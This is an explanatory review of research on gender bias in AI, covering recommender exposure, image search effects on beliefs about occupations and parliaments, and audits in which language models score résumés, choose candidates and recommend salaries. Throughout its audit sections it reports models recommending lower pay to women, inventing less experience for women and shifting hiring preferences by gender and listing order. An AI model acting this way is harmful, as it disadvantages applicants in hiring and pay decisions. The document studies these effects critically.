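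Ghosh and Wilson say that recent research on the harms of AI output has mostly concerned representational harm. They support this with three examples but no count of studies, so their claim is better read as the impression of two people who know the field.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, say that researchers have established ways of evaluating representational harm but have lacked standard tests for allocative harm. They describe JobFair as one of the first significant exceptions. In that test, language models score and rank résumés with varied demographic details. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, also says that the best-known tests measure stereotyping, and that tests of allocation concentrate on employment. To cover other needs, Lukk built a test from 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education.

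Lukk also lists eight earlier audits of how language models rate people or decide between them, all published since 2023. The figure of four is therefore out of date for language research, even if researchers still study representational harm more. None of these three works repeats the separate count of motives and techniques, which would show whether researchers now measure the losses they say they are worried about.

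### Why recommender research counts exposure

Studies of gender in recommendations typically measure the share that goes to books or music by women, according to Ekstrand and colleagues. A recommender system produces an ordered list, and the easiest things to calculate from it are who appears and how high they rank. Tan and colleagues concentrate on exposure for a different reason: a recommender system's job is to distribute content, so they regard the unequal distribution of information and exposure as its central form of bias. They also note that research on images and language has given depiction substantial attention.

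The available data encourage the same choice. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2022) analysed 157 papers and found that most proposed or tested algorithms on stored data. More than a third used a version of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, although some versions contain no sensitive information about users. Researchers can still use the ratings alone to calculate how often software recommends obscure films, and many papers used popularity to separate the favoured group from the neglected one. Only a few papers used data on jobs, where unfair recommendations could cost someone income. Deldjoo and colleagues doubt that recommending popular films is unfair in itself, since some films are obscure because of their poor quality.

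Researchers still study exposure on its own. A chapter of *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines only measures of how evenly a system recommends individual items, leaving aside whether users would want them.

Network structure is harder to study, partly because it takes many users and many rounds to appear. Only 16 of the 157 papers allowed the users or items to change over time. Tan and colleagues had to run 160 test accounts through 150 steps each, whereas anyone can download a file of ratings. Habit is another reason. Ferrara points out that computer scientists long judged software by its errors on data points assumed to be independent, and that fairness research continued to treat people as separate cases. A formula that compares the women and men in a table doesn't include the connections between them. Researchers who did study separation between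 users mostly looked at political opinion, according to Tan and colleagues, and seldom at gender.

The surveys may also undercount research on networks. Deldjoo and colleagues began by searching titles for combinations such as "fair" with "recommend" or "bias" with "ranking". *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, by Avin and colleagues, has none of these words in its title. Following citations would recover some such papers, but this kind of search can easily miss a field that uses different terms.

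Measures of exposure can capture more than allocative harm. In *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, Wu (2022) argues that unequal exposure can both withhold economic opportunities and amplify stereotypes, and proposes measures of how much exposure each group of items gets among each group of users. Suppose a site shows one vacancy to each of 100 men and 100 women. It shows an engineering job to 80 men and 20 women, and a nursing job to the other 20 men and 80 women. Each job gets 100 showings and each person sees one job, so an auditor who checks only those totals will find them equal. To find the disparity, the auditor has to count how many men and how many women saw each job.

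### Why generative AI drew attention to depiction

Researchers can look for stereotypes directly in the text or images that a chatbot or image generator produces. Testing for allocative harm takes more preparation, because they have to set up a hypothetical decision, supply the applicants and decide what a fair result would be.

Developers also release general models before knowing what customers will do with them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 developers' reports published when models were released and 248 later sources. It covered seven subjects that researchers can often assess without knowing how people will use the model, one of which was bias, stereotypes and representational harms. It excluded inequality because that depends on what happens after release. This is a sensible way to compare general models, but it means that the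 study doesn't show how much work goes into allocative harm. For the same reason, people who test a model before release tend to study how it depicts people.

Outside researchers have done most of this work. Reuel and colleagues found that they covered bias more broadly and rigorously than developers, whose own reporting was sparse and declining. Even a small outside study can be useful. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a study by Gorska and Jemielniak that used 99 images from nine generators, about eleven from each, and found that the vast majority of the pictured doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists were men. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate for any one generator, but it is enough to show a strong tendency across them.

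Published tests are also easy to reuse, which favours research on harms that already have them. Companies don't necessarily rely on the results, though. Six of the 12 practitioners interviewed for *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* were uneasy about public tests because the questions may have been in a model's training data, so the model could score well without being less biased.

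The division between fields is becoming harder to maintain as recommender systems take on generative models. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), all at Pinterest, argue in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* that combining the two calls for a wider list of harms. They say a system may keep a characteristic that a user has revealed, replace it with a wrong one or ignore it. Suppose a woman searches for work boots in women's sizes, and a language model rewrites her search before it reaches the recommender. If the model drops the word "women's", she gets a page of men's boots. If it keeps the word but adds "stylish", she may get boots that she can't safely wear on a building site. An auditor who counted only how often each brand appeared would miss both mistakes.

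## Whether biased depictions lead to biased decisions

Crawford claimed that representational harm is at the root of allocative harm. This could mean only that some stereotyped or demeaning depictions cause some unfair decisions. A stronger reading is that unfair decisions generally result from such depictions, so correcting the depictions would largely correct the decisions.

The advertising evidence counts against the claim that biased decisions always stem from biased depictions. Lambrecht and Tucker's field test suggested that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for science careers because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. If that is right, the gap didn't depend on any person or model treating women as unsuited to science.

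To support the modest reading, researchers have to show how a depiction affects a decision. A model could learn a stereotype from text and apply it when scoring applicants. People could also see skewed pictures, form a false idea of who does a job, and act on it when they hire or vote.

### From a model's associations to its mistakes

Many of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed assumed that a stereotype in a word embedding would affect the programs built on it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They compared measures of bias in a model's representations (intrinsic) with measures of bias in how it performs a task (extrinsic).

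The team trained hundreds of models on English and Spanish embeddings, after making some embeddings more biased and others less. Some models worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech. The team scored each embedding with the word-embedding association test, then measured how unequally the model trained on it performed for different groups. If the associations caused the mistakes, models trained on the most stereotyped embeddings should have performed the most unequally. The team found no reliable correlation that held across both tasks and both languages.

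Bias in a word embedding may be only loosely linked to bias in the decisions of a program that uses it. Suppose an embedding places "surgeon" close to "he", and a program has to decide who "she" is in the sentence "The surgeon told the nurse that she was late". If the program has learned from many such sentences to rely on word order, the association does no harm. Another program might start from a balanced embedding but learn from sentences in which nearly every "she" is a nurse, and it would still choose the nurse.

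An embedding's bias score therefore predicts discrimination poorly. This is limited evidence against Crawford's claim, because people don't read embeddings and neither task involved hiring anyone. A stereotype in a model's written output is a more plausible cause of discrimination, since an employer or another program can act on it.

### Equal averages and unequal shortlists

Researchers who test the decision itself can still miss a bias if they compare only average scores. In a hypothetical example, a model rates ten job applicants, and the employer interviews only the two with the highest scores.

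| | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 78, 76, 75, 74, 72 | 75 |
| Men | 90, 84, 73, 67, 61 | 75 |

The share of women among those interviewed depends on how many people the employer interviews, even though an auditor who compares average scores will find no gap. If the employer interviews two people, both will be men. If it interviews four, two will be women, and if it interviews eight, all five women will be included but only three of the men. A model could produce this pattern by giving women middling scores whatever their records, which would hurt the best-qualified women and help the least qualified.

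Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*, checked whether common bias measures predict who gets selected. They tested ten language models on two allocation tasks, one of which was screening résumés. Measures that compared the groups' averages, or the overall distance between their distributions of scores, did not reliably predict gaps in selection. A measure that compares applicants in pairs did much better. For women and men, it can be written as

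P(a woman outscores a man) − P(a man outscores a woman)

where each probability is the share of all possible pairs.

Even this measure can mislead about a particular shortlist. The ten applicants form 25 pairs of a woman and a man. The woman has the higher score in 14 pairs and the man in 11, so the measure is (14 − 11) ÷ 25, or 0.12 in women's favour, even though a shortlist of the top two would contain no women. An auditor who knows how many people the employer will interview would do better to count the women and men who would make the shortlist.

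### Models that write résumés and then judge them

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, studied depictions and decisions in the same experiment. Language models wrote résumés for imaginary applicants, and language models then screened them. Elass (2024) registered the plan from Bocconi University in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Each prompt in that plan has three versions, which describe the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

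The six models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian technology news site. The models produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation.

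The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender and trained a separate program to guess the gender of the person each résumé described. It was right 81% of the time, so deleting names didn't hide gender, as with De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure, which applies only to the generated résumés, doesn't measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

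When the models scored the applicants, the direction of the gap depended on the occupation.

| Occupations | Women's scores compared with men's |
| --- | --- |
| Women hold no more than 10% of the jobs | About 2.7% lower |
| Women hold more than 80% of the jobs | Higher by about the same amount |
| All 98 together | Almost no difference |

An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would have passed the models. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches about AI at Toulouse Business School, comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That overstates the result a little, because if the gap runs from a penalty at one end to a bonus at the other, it is probably close to zero for some occupations in between. But an audit of résumés for the Mexican labour market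 supports the general pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found that a model scored women applying to drive trucks higher when they were presented as men, and men applying to be nurses higher when they were presented as women.

Even a gap of 2.7% matters near a cut-off. In a simulated hiring process, women's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in occupations where women held fewer than 10% of the jobs. This difference is more serious when fewer people pass. If half the men passed, 45.2% of the women would, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be about 0.90. If only a tenth of the men passed, 5.2% of the women would, and the ratio would fall to 0.52.

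#### How much of the gap came from the depiction

The experiment separated two sources of this gap. Changing only the stated gender on an otherwise identical résumé changed the models' scores. The wording that models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. A woman could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it.

Stereotyped depictions do not seem to fully explain biased decisions. When researchers supplied detailed facts about the applicants' education and experience, the résumés became less stereotyped, but the models still showed bias in assessing them. If the depictions were the whole cause, making them less stereotyped should have removed that bias, though the experiment was not quite a direct test of this.

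A defender of Crawford could reply that this remaining bias is itself representational. Perhaps a model marks down a female electrician because it learned from millions of sentences and captions in which electricians are men. That is plausible and fits the pattern in the table. But the experiment changed the résumés, not the text the models had learned from, so it can't show how different text would affect the scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the answer.

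#### Pay, and an earlier version of the result

The models also recommended salaries. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested on average 1.6% less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference could reach about $186. When the researchers signalled gender by a first name instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more.

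A low salary recommendation could lead to lower pay if the applicant trusts it. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request at an interview doesn't see the figure it would have given a man, so she may take $4,921 as a neutral estimate of what her work is worth. However, the experiment didn't track actual salary negotiations, and an employer may ignore the request or offer a fixed rate.

The average result appears to have changed since the project's early stages. In a December seminar abstract, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, and that the bias grew when models both produced and screened the applications. Newer models or a different mix of occupations could explain the shift to an average near zero. Either way, the average for one set of models is a poor predictor of the average for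 the next. The finding that the effects were worst in male-dominated occupations has been more consistent.

#### Whether wording can decide a shortlist

The differences in wording were often matters of emphasis, but *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) shows that emphasis could keep an applicant from getting an interview, at least with one common type of screening. The study did not concern gender. It took real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT, had three open-weight models rewrite the résumés, and ranked applicants by how closely each résumé resembled the posting.

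After a single rewrite, more than half of the top five in a pool of 20 lost their places. A check against the originals flagged between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Replacing or removing those sentences undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five were still displaced. So a change of wording can move someone off a shortlist even when the remaining text is accurate. A model that consistently words women's experience differently from men's could therefore change who gets interviewed, though Pappalardo's study doesn't show in which direction.

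Models can also invent different facts for women and men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), a paper in *Nature*, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more than 34,500 résumés covering 54 occupations. According to Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT gave the hypothetical women work histories that made them younger and less experienced. It then rated older men's résumés highest, even though it had generated them from the same initial information as the women's.

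In this case the depiction clearly affects the decision, because a screener has an ordinary reason to prefer the more experienced applicant. The unfairness happened earlier, when the model invented the experience. An applicant who supplies her real dates and jobs leaves the model much less to invent, and *Automating inequality?* likewise found that detailed facts made the résumés less stereotyped. The danger is greater for someone who gives a model only a name and a job title and submits whatever it writes.

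### What pictures do to beliefs about work

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google image results for occupations with US employment figures. The results somewhat exaggerated existing gender imbalances and under-represented women overall. For example, women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives.

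The team then showed people altered search results and asked them to estimate how many women worked in each occupation. The altered results shifted the estimates only slightly, accounting for about 7% of people's later answers, and earlier beliefs mattered far more. People also rated a page of results more highly when it matched the stereotype of the job, which gives a search company that follows its users' preferences a reason to keep the stereotype.

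Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of 37 countries and found that more men appeared where there was less gender equality. They then showed nearly 400 Americans pictures of people in jobs that few can describe, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gemstones), so that existing impressions would have less influence than they would for familiar jobs such as nurse or surgeon. The mix of women and men in the pictures matched the search results from either more equal or less equal countries.

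Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to imagine the workers as men. Those who saw the more balanced pictures moved away from that assumption, while those who saw mostly men kept it. The pictures also affected whether participants chose a woman or a man for the job. Choosing a candidate is closer to a decision than estimating percentages is, but the choice was hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants. The effect was probably also larger because the jobs were obscure, whereas a hospital manager who has worked with hundreds of nurses has better evidence about them than a page of search results provides.

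In *Online images amplify gender bias* (*Nature*, 2024), Guilbeault and colleagues measured the gender associations of 3,495 social categories, such as "banker", in more than a million online images and billions of words of text. They found stronger associations in the images. In an experiment with about 450 Americans, people who searched for images of occupations had more gender-biased beliefs afterwards than people who searched for written descriptions. The image group still showed stronger implicit bias three days later, and few other experiments have measured effects beyond a single session. Because the experiment compared images with text rather than skewed images with balanced ones, some of the difference may arise because pictures generally affect people more than text does.

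The team's 2025 paper also examined age, in an experiment with over 450 people that Science News describes in *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. One group searched Google Images for several dozen occupations, uploaded pictures of workers, and recorded each person's gender and apparent age. Compared with a control group, they formed beliefs that linked age and gender more strongly, and their stated hiring preferences shifted in the same direction. To check that women didn't merely look younger because of cosmetics or photo filters, the researchers also used nine language models to examine online text. Lower-status jobs such as secretary were associated with younger women, and higher-status ones such as chairman with older men.

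These experiments leave little doubt that pictures can change what people believe about an occupation. The size of the effect is less clear, because it was small for familiar jobs and the studies measured different outcomes. Participants had no job to fill, so the hiring results are stated preferences or hypothetical choices.

### Pictures of parliaments

Politics provides a more detailed test, because anyone can check how many seats women hold. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (2026), Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova first measured how Google depicts legislatures and then tested how skewed depictions affect voters.

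The first audit covered Google image searches for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries. Each search included the local word for "person" so that the results wouldn't be mostly buildings, and software classified the faces as female or male. Women made up 29.2% of the people in results for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper ones. Women held 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide, so on average the results were close to the actual share. Google showed significantly too few women for 20 chambers and too many for 21. The United States Senate was among the 20, with a shortfall of 5.8 percentage points.

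The experiments used a much heavier skew, with about nine men for every woman. The team recruited 304 Americans and 303 Britons, who looked for at least 20 seconds at an imitation results page for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Some pages had this skew, while others showed equal numbers of women and men. Participants estimated women's share of the seats before and after viewing the page.

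People who saw the skewed page estimated about 11 points too low on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. The difference between the groups was 0.93 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. Yet the balanced page was inaccurate, since women held 29% of the seats in the House of Representatives. People evidently combine a page of pictures with what they already think rather than copying its proportions.

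The two pages in the experiment differed by about 40 points in the share of women and produced estimates about 11 points apart, or a little over a quarter of a point per point of difference. If the effect were proportional, Google's shortfall of 5.8 points for the Senate would lower people's estimates by roughly 1.6 points. The experiment shows that skewed pictures can mislead voters, but Google's real pages would probably mislead them much less.

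A second experiment, with 781 Americans, varied race as well as gender. The table shows how people's estimates differed from those of participants who saw a balanced page.

| Who was scarce in the pictures | Estimated share of women | Estimated share of nonwhite members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 11.5 points lower | – |
| Nonwhite politicians | – | 10.6 points lower |
| Both | 9.5 points lower | 12.5 points lower |

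#### From a wrong estimate to a vote

Rohrbach and colleagues connect these estimates to elections through *strategic discrimination*. Voters may have nothing against a female candidate but withhold support because they think other voters won't elect a woman. If pictures make women in parliament seem rarer, they could also make women seem less electable, and a female candidate could then lose votes even among people who would like her to win.

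To test the middle step, the team asked participants how electable women were compared with men, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then estimated the *indirect effect* of the pictures, meaning the part that runs through people's changed estimates. In its simplest form this is a product:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the effect of the pictures on the estimate, and *b* is how much the electability rating differs between people whose estimates differ by one point, with the pictures held fixed. The result was −0.17, less than 2% of the scale. A similar calculation for whether people felt the government listened to them gave −0.19 on a five-point scale.

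The evidence for *a* is stronger than the evidence for *b*. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, so *a* is an experimental result, but *b* is only a correlation because they couldn't assign beliefs the same way. Someone who is gloomy about politics may both underestimate the number of women in parliament and doubt that women can win, without either belief causing the other. The pictures could also affect judgments of electability by some other path, which would add to the indirect effect or cancel it.

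The second experiment repeated the analysis with better questions, including one in which participants sorted eight named candidates by their chances of winning. All nine combinations of picture and outcome gave negative indirect effects, and this consistency makes a real effect on perceived electability more likely. But participants were predicting how other people would vote, and none cast a vote themselves. The effect on whether people felt heard did not appear among Republicans, and pictures that left out women did not affect men's sense of being heard.

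### Which comes first

The parliamentary audits also contain evidence that election results influence depictions. Countries that elected more women had more women in their search results. In the team's second audit, which covered 11 countries and 152,098 images, each extra percentage point in women's share of seats was associated with an extra half a percentage point in their share of the images. If voters elected more women, the images would probably change without anyone at Google adjusting them. The distribution of seats therefore looks like a cause of the depiction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that depiction is the root cause.

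A weaker form of Crawford's claim could hold if biased depictions and biased decisions reinforce each other. Women would win few seats, so the pictures would show few women, so voters would think women can't win and elect few of them. The available figures allow a crude estimate of this loop's strength. A one-point drop in women's share of seats is associated with a half-point drop in their share of the pictures, and each point in the pictures moves voters' estimates by a little over a quarter of a point. A one-point drop in seats would therefore lower voters' estimates by about 0.14 points. To sustain the loop, each one-point fall in those estimates would have to reduce women's share of seats by about seven points, which is hard to believe. On these numbers, the pictures might slow a change in women's representation but wouldn't prevent it.

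The calculation could be badly off. Its first figure comes from comparing countries, which differ in much besides their search results, and its second comes from people looking at pictures for 20 seconds. Someone who sees similar pictures every week for years might be affected much more, or might stop noticing them.

It is also uncertain whether biased depictions affect real careers. Bot Mutiny notes that *Automating inequality?* measured neither actual recruitment nor lost wages, and the experiments with pictures followed people for days at most. A skewed depiction might discourage a girl from a subject at fourteen and affect her earnings at forty, but a three-day experiment can't detect that.

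A job board could run a shorter form of the test by randomly showing each woman one of two versions of an employer's page, identical except for the number of women in the photographs, and counting who applies. Suppose 10% of women apply after seeing the balanced version and the board wants to detect a fall to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 13,500 women for each version. That is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a large job board, which could also record which applicants employers interviewed and hired.

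## Whether language models favour men or women in hiring

When researchers ask language models to choose between applicants who differ only in gender, the models usually favour women slightly. When asked what salary an applicant should request, they usually suggest less for women. The *PNAS* résumé study found almost no gender difference in scores overall, but lower scores for women in occupations where few women work. These results can all be true because the audits tested different tasks.

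### How a correspondence experiment works on a model

Researchers have run correspondence experiments on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the method to language models. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and had GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5. Women received the top rating somewhat more often than men. That could have been bias in their favour, but the women might also have been better qualified. To remove any difference in qualifications, the team took these steps:

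1. They selected the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded interview, and transcribed the interviews.
2. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and similar details.
3. They asked the models to state each applicant's gender and race. In most cases the answers matched the intended ones over 90% of the time.
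4. They had eight models rate every version and compared the averages.

Every applicant now appeared as both a woman and a man, so any difference between the women's and men's average scores had to come from the changed details. The women's versions scored moderately higher. With GPT-3.5, the gap remained when the team reworded the instructions, told the model to follow American anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the vacancy to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

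The method can miss some bias. If a company's software deletes names and pronouns before the model reads an application, the woman's and man's versions become identical and the experiment shows no gap. Other details can still reveal gender, as they did in *Bias in Bios*. Gaebler and colleagues therefore regard the method as a conservative test.

The result also depends on what the model has to produce. A model might rate a woman at 8.02 out of 10 and an otherwise identical man at 8.00. If it reports whole numbers, it gives both an 8 and an auditor finds no gap. If it has to pick one of them, it picks the woman every time. If it answers yes or no to each, it treats them alike unless the pass mark falls between 8.00 and 8.02. A question about pay is different, because a model could answer it from what women and men usually earn, regardless of how it rated the applicant's ability.

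### Audits in which women do better

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, women's advantage was negligible, and no model showed a significant gap.

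The models also chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Each gender came first equally often, so the order can't have produced the preference for women. It would matter to an employer who didn't swap the names, though. Rozado's two percentages together imply these rates:

| Listed first | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man | 43.4% | 56.6% |

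A man listed first had a better chance than a woman listed second. If an employer's software listed applicants in order of arrival, and men tended to apply sooner, models that favoured women in the audit could favour men in practice. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports growing support for comparing candidates side by side, on the grounds that relative judgments are more consistent. This problem could therefore become more common.

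Language models have also favoured women when scoring résumés. JobFair, the 2024 résumé test mentioned earlier, tested ten models on jobs in healthcare, finance and construction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten models disadvantaged men in at least one industry, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in Japan, where women fill only about 11% of managerial posts. They converted 60 of JobFair's American résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 female and 12 male names, and had five models score them in Japanese. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. The preference for female names was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet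 4.6, and was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Because the career histories were American, the results are better evidence of how models respond to Japanese names and instructions than of how they would score real Japanese applicants.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used yes-or-no decisions. They took about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, invented matching applicants, and asked 13 models whether to call each one for a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a woman and a man who differed only in name. Pairs that got the same answer reveal no preference, so the gap is

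(pairs where only the man gets a call − pairs where only the woman does) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048, or 1.9 percentage points in men's favour. Of the 13 models, it was the only one that significantly favoured men. Ten favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Only the man called | Only the woman called | Gap in percentage points |
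| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 834 | 1,087 | 0.53 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | Not significant |

Most of these gaps are small. The largest, Claude 3 Haiku's, is not, because the model called back only about a quarter of applicants. It called back roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women. The men's rate was about 0.79 times the women's, just below the 0.8 at which American regulators start to regard a difference as a warning sign.

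Changing the name changed Gemini's decision in 3,759 pairs, or 7.8% of them, but the average hides this because the changes helped women and men about equally often. Some of these changes probably reflect general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that models that retrieve résumés can react as much to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in gender or race. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name still has grounds for complaint, but the cause may not be sexism.

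### Audits in which women do worse

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six small open models 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to recommend one of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Most of the models favoured men, but the results varied widely. Ministral 8B chose the woman for 1.4% of the advertisements, Llama 3.1 8B for 41% and Gemma 2 9B for 87.3%.

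They then adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for exactly half of the advertisements. Most of the models still chose women for the lower-paid jobs, which an auditor who only counted women and men would miss. Among these models, the gap in advertised pay ranged from about 9% for Llama 3.1 to about 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 instead chose women for better-paid jobs.

Some audits find no clear preference for men or women. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o scored men's names slightly higher for jobs in information technology and women's names slightly higher for those in human resources.

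The evidence about pay is more consistent. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models playing a hiring manager three separate questions: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and how much to offer. Across 120 real résumés, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money.

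The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across industries. The largest gap in any industry was 11 cents, for consultants, and came from the model made by the French company Mistral. Each question was a separate request, so the lower offers weren't a side effect of hiring more women.

The most detailed study of pay concerns advice to applicants. In an earlier experiment, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what opening salary a user should propose for a job in Denver. TNW (2025), a technology news site, reported one pair of answers in which OpenAI's o3 suggested $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to an otherwise identical man. One pair can't show how the model usually answers, because its answers vary from one request to the next.

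In the main experiment of *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), four models answered 80,000 requests that signalled gender only by a first name and pronouns. On average, all four recommended higher salary targets to men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also gave men a wider negotiating range.

The models then ranked 25 other terms that an applicant might negotiate. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. The requests included nothing about children or family. Five hundred American adults had separately rated how well each term fitted a traditional breadwinner or caregiver, and the models' rankings matched those ratings closely (an absolute correlation of 0.71). In an earlier experiment with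 open-ended questions, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

### Whether alignment training explains the preference for women

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text. They then train it further on selected examples and human judgments, so that it follows instructions and respects social norms. This later stage, called alignment training, often includes efforts to reduce prejudice. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of their audit, that alignment training might have produced the preference for women.

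Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested this idea on 29 models and 177 American occupations. Each model compared 70,800 pairs of résumés that stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. The two applicants usually differed in their qualifications as well, so Wang and colleagues estimated the separate effect of gender, *β* (beta), with an equation of this form:

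ln[P(choose the woman) ÷ P(choose the man)] = *β* + effects of qualifications, race, disability and order

For the models with alignment training, *β* was 0.119, which means they chose women about 13% more often than equally qualified men (*e*^0.119 ≈ 1.13), or about 53 times in 100. An extra year of education had about the same effect. Human employers show the same tendency more weakly, favouring women by 4% in a review of 169 correspondence experiments that Wang and colleagues cite.

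To isolate the effect of alignment training, the team compared ten models with versions of the same models from before that training. Training increased women's advantage by 396%, but from a very small starting point. The reported change in *β* was 0.101, which implies a rise from about 0.026 to 0.127. In a hundred choices between a man and a woman who were otherwise equal, the woman would be chosen about 51 times before the training and 53 times after it.

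Before alignment training, the models also gave almost no weight to qualifications. Training made them respond much more to everything on the résumé. The weight on gender became 4.96 times as large (a 396% increase) and the weights on qualifications became 3.35 to 4.52 times as large, so gender came to matter roughly 10% to 50% more relative to qualifications. This relative increase is the best evidence that alignment training contributes to the preference, but most of the 396% increase seems to come from models learning to do the task at all.

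The training also introduced a penalty for women whose résumés listed no work experience, which partly offset their advantage.

Gao and colleagues offer a related explanation. Only their oldest model favoured men, and they suggest that later alignment training reversed the bias. But their panel had only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and other audits found that it favoured women. It rated women higher for the Texas teaching jobs and disadvantaged men in every industry in JobFair. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the same generation of model can seemingly favour either gender, depending on the task.

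| Audit | Models tested | Who did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Women |
| JobFair | Ten, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Women, in seven models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | LLaMA 2 (three sizes), Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Women in hiring, men in pay |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Granite 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Men, in most models |
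| Rozado | 22, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 | Women |
| Wang and colleagues | 29, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Olmo 3 32B | Women |
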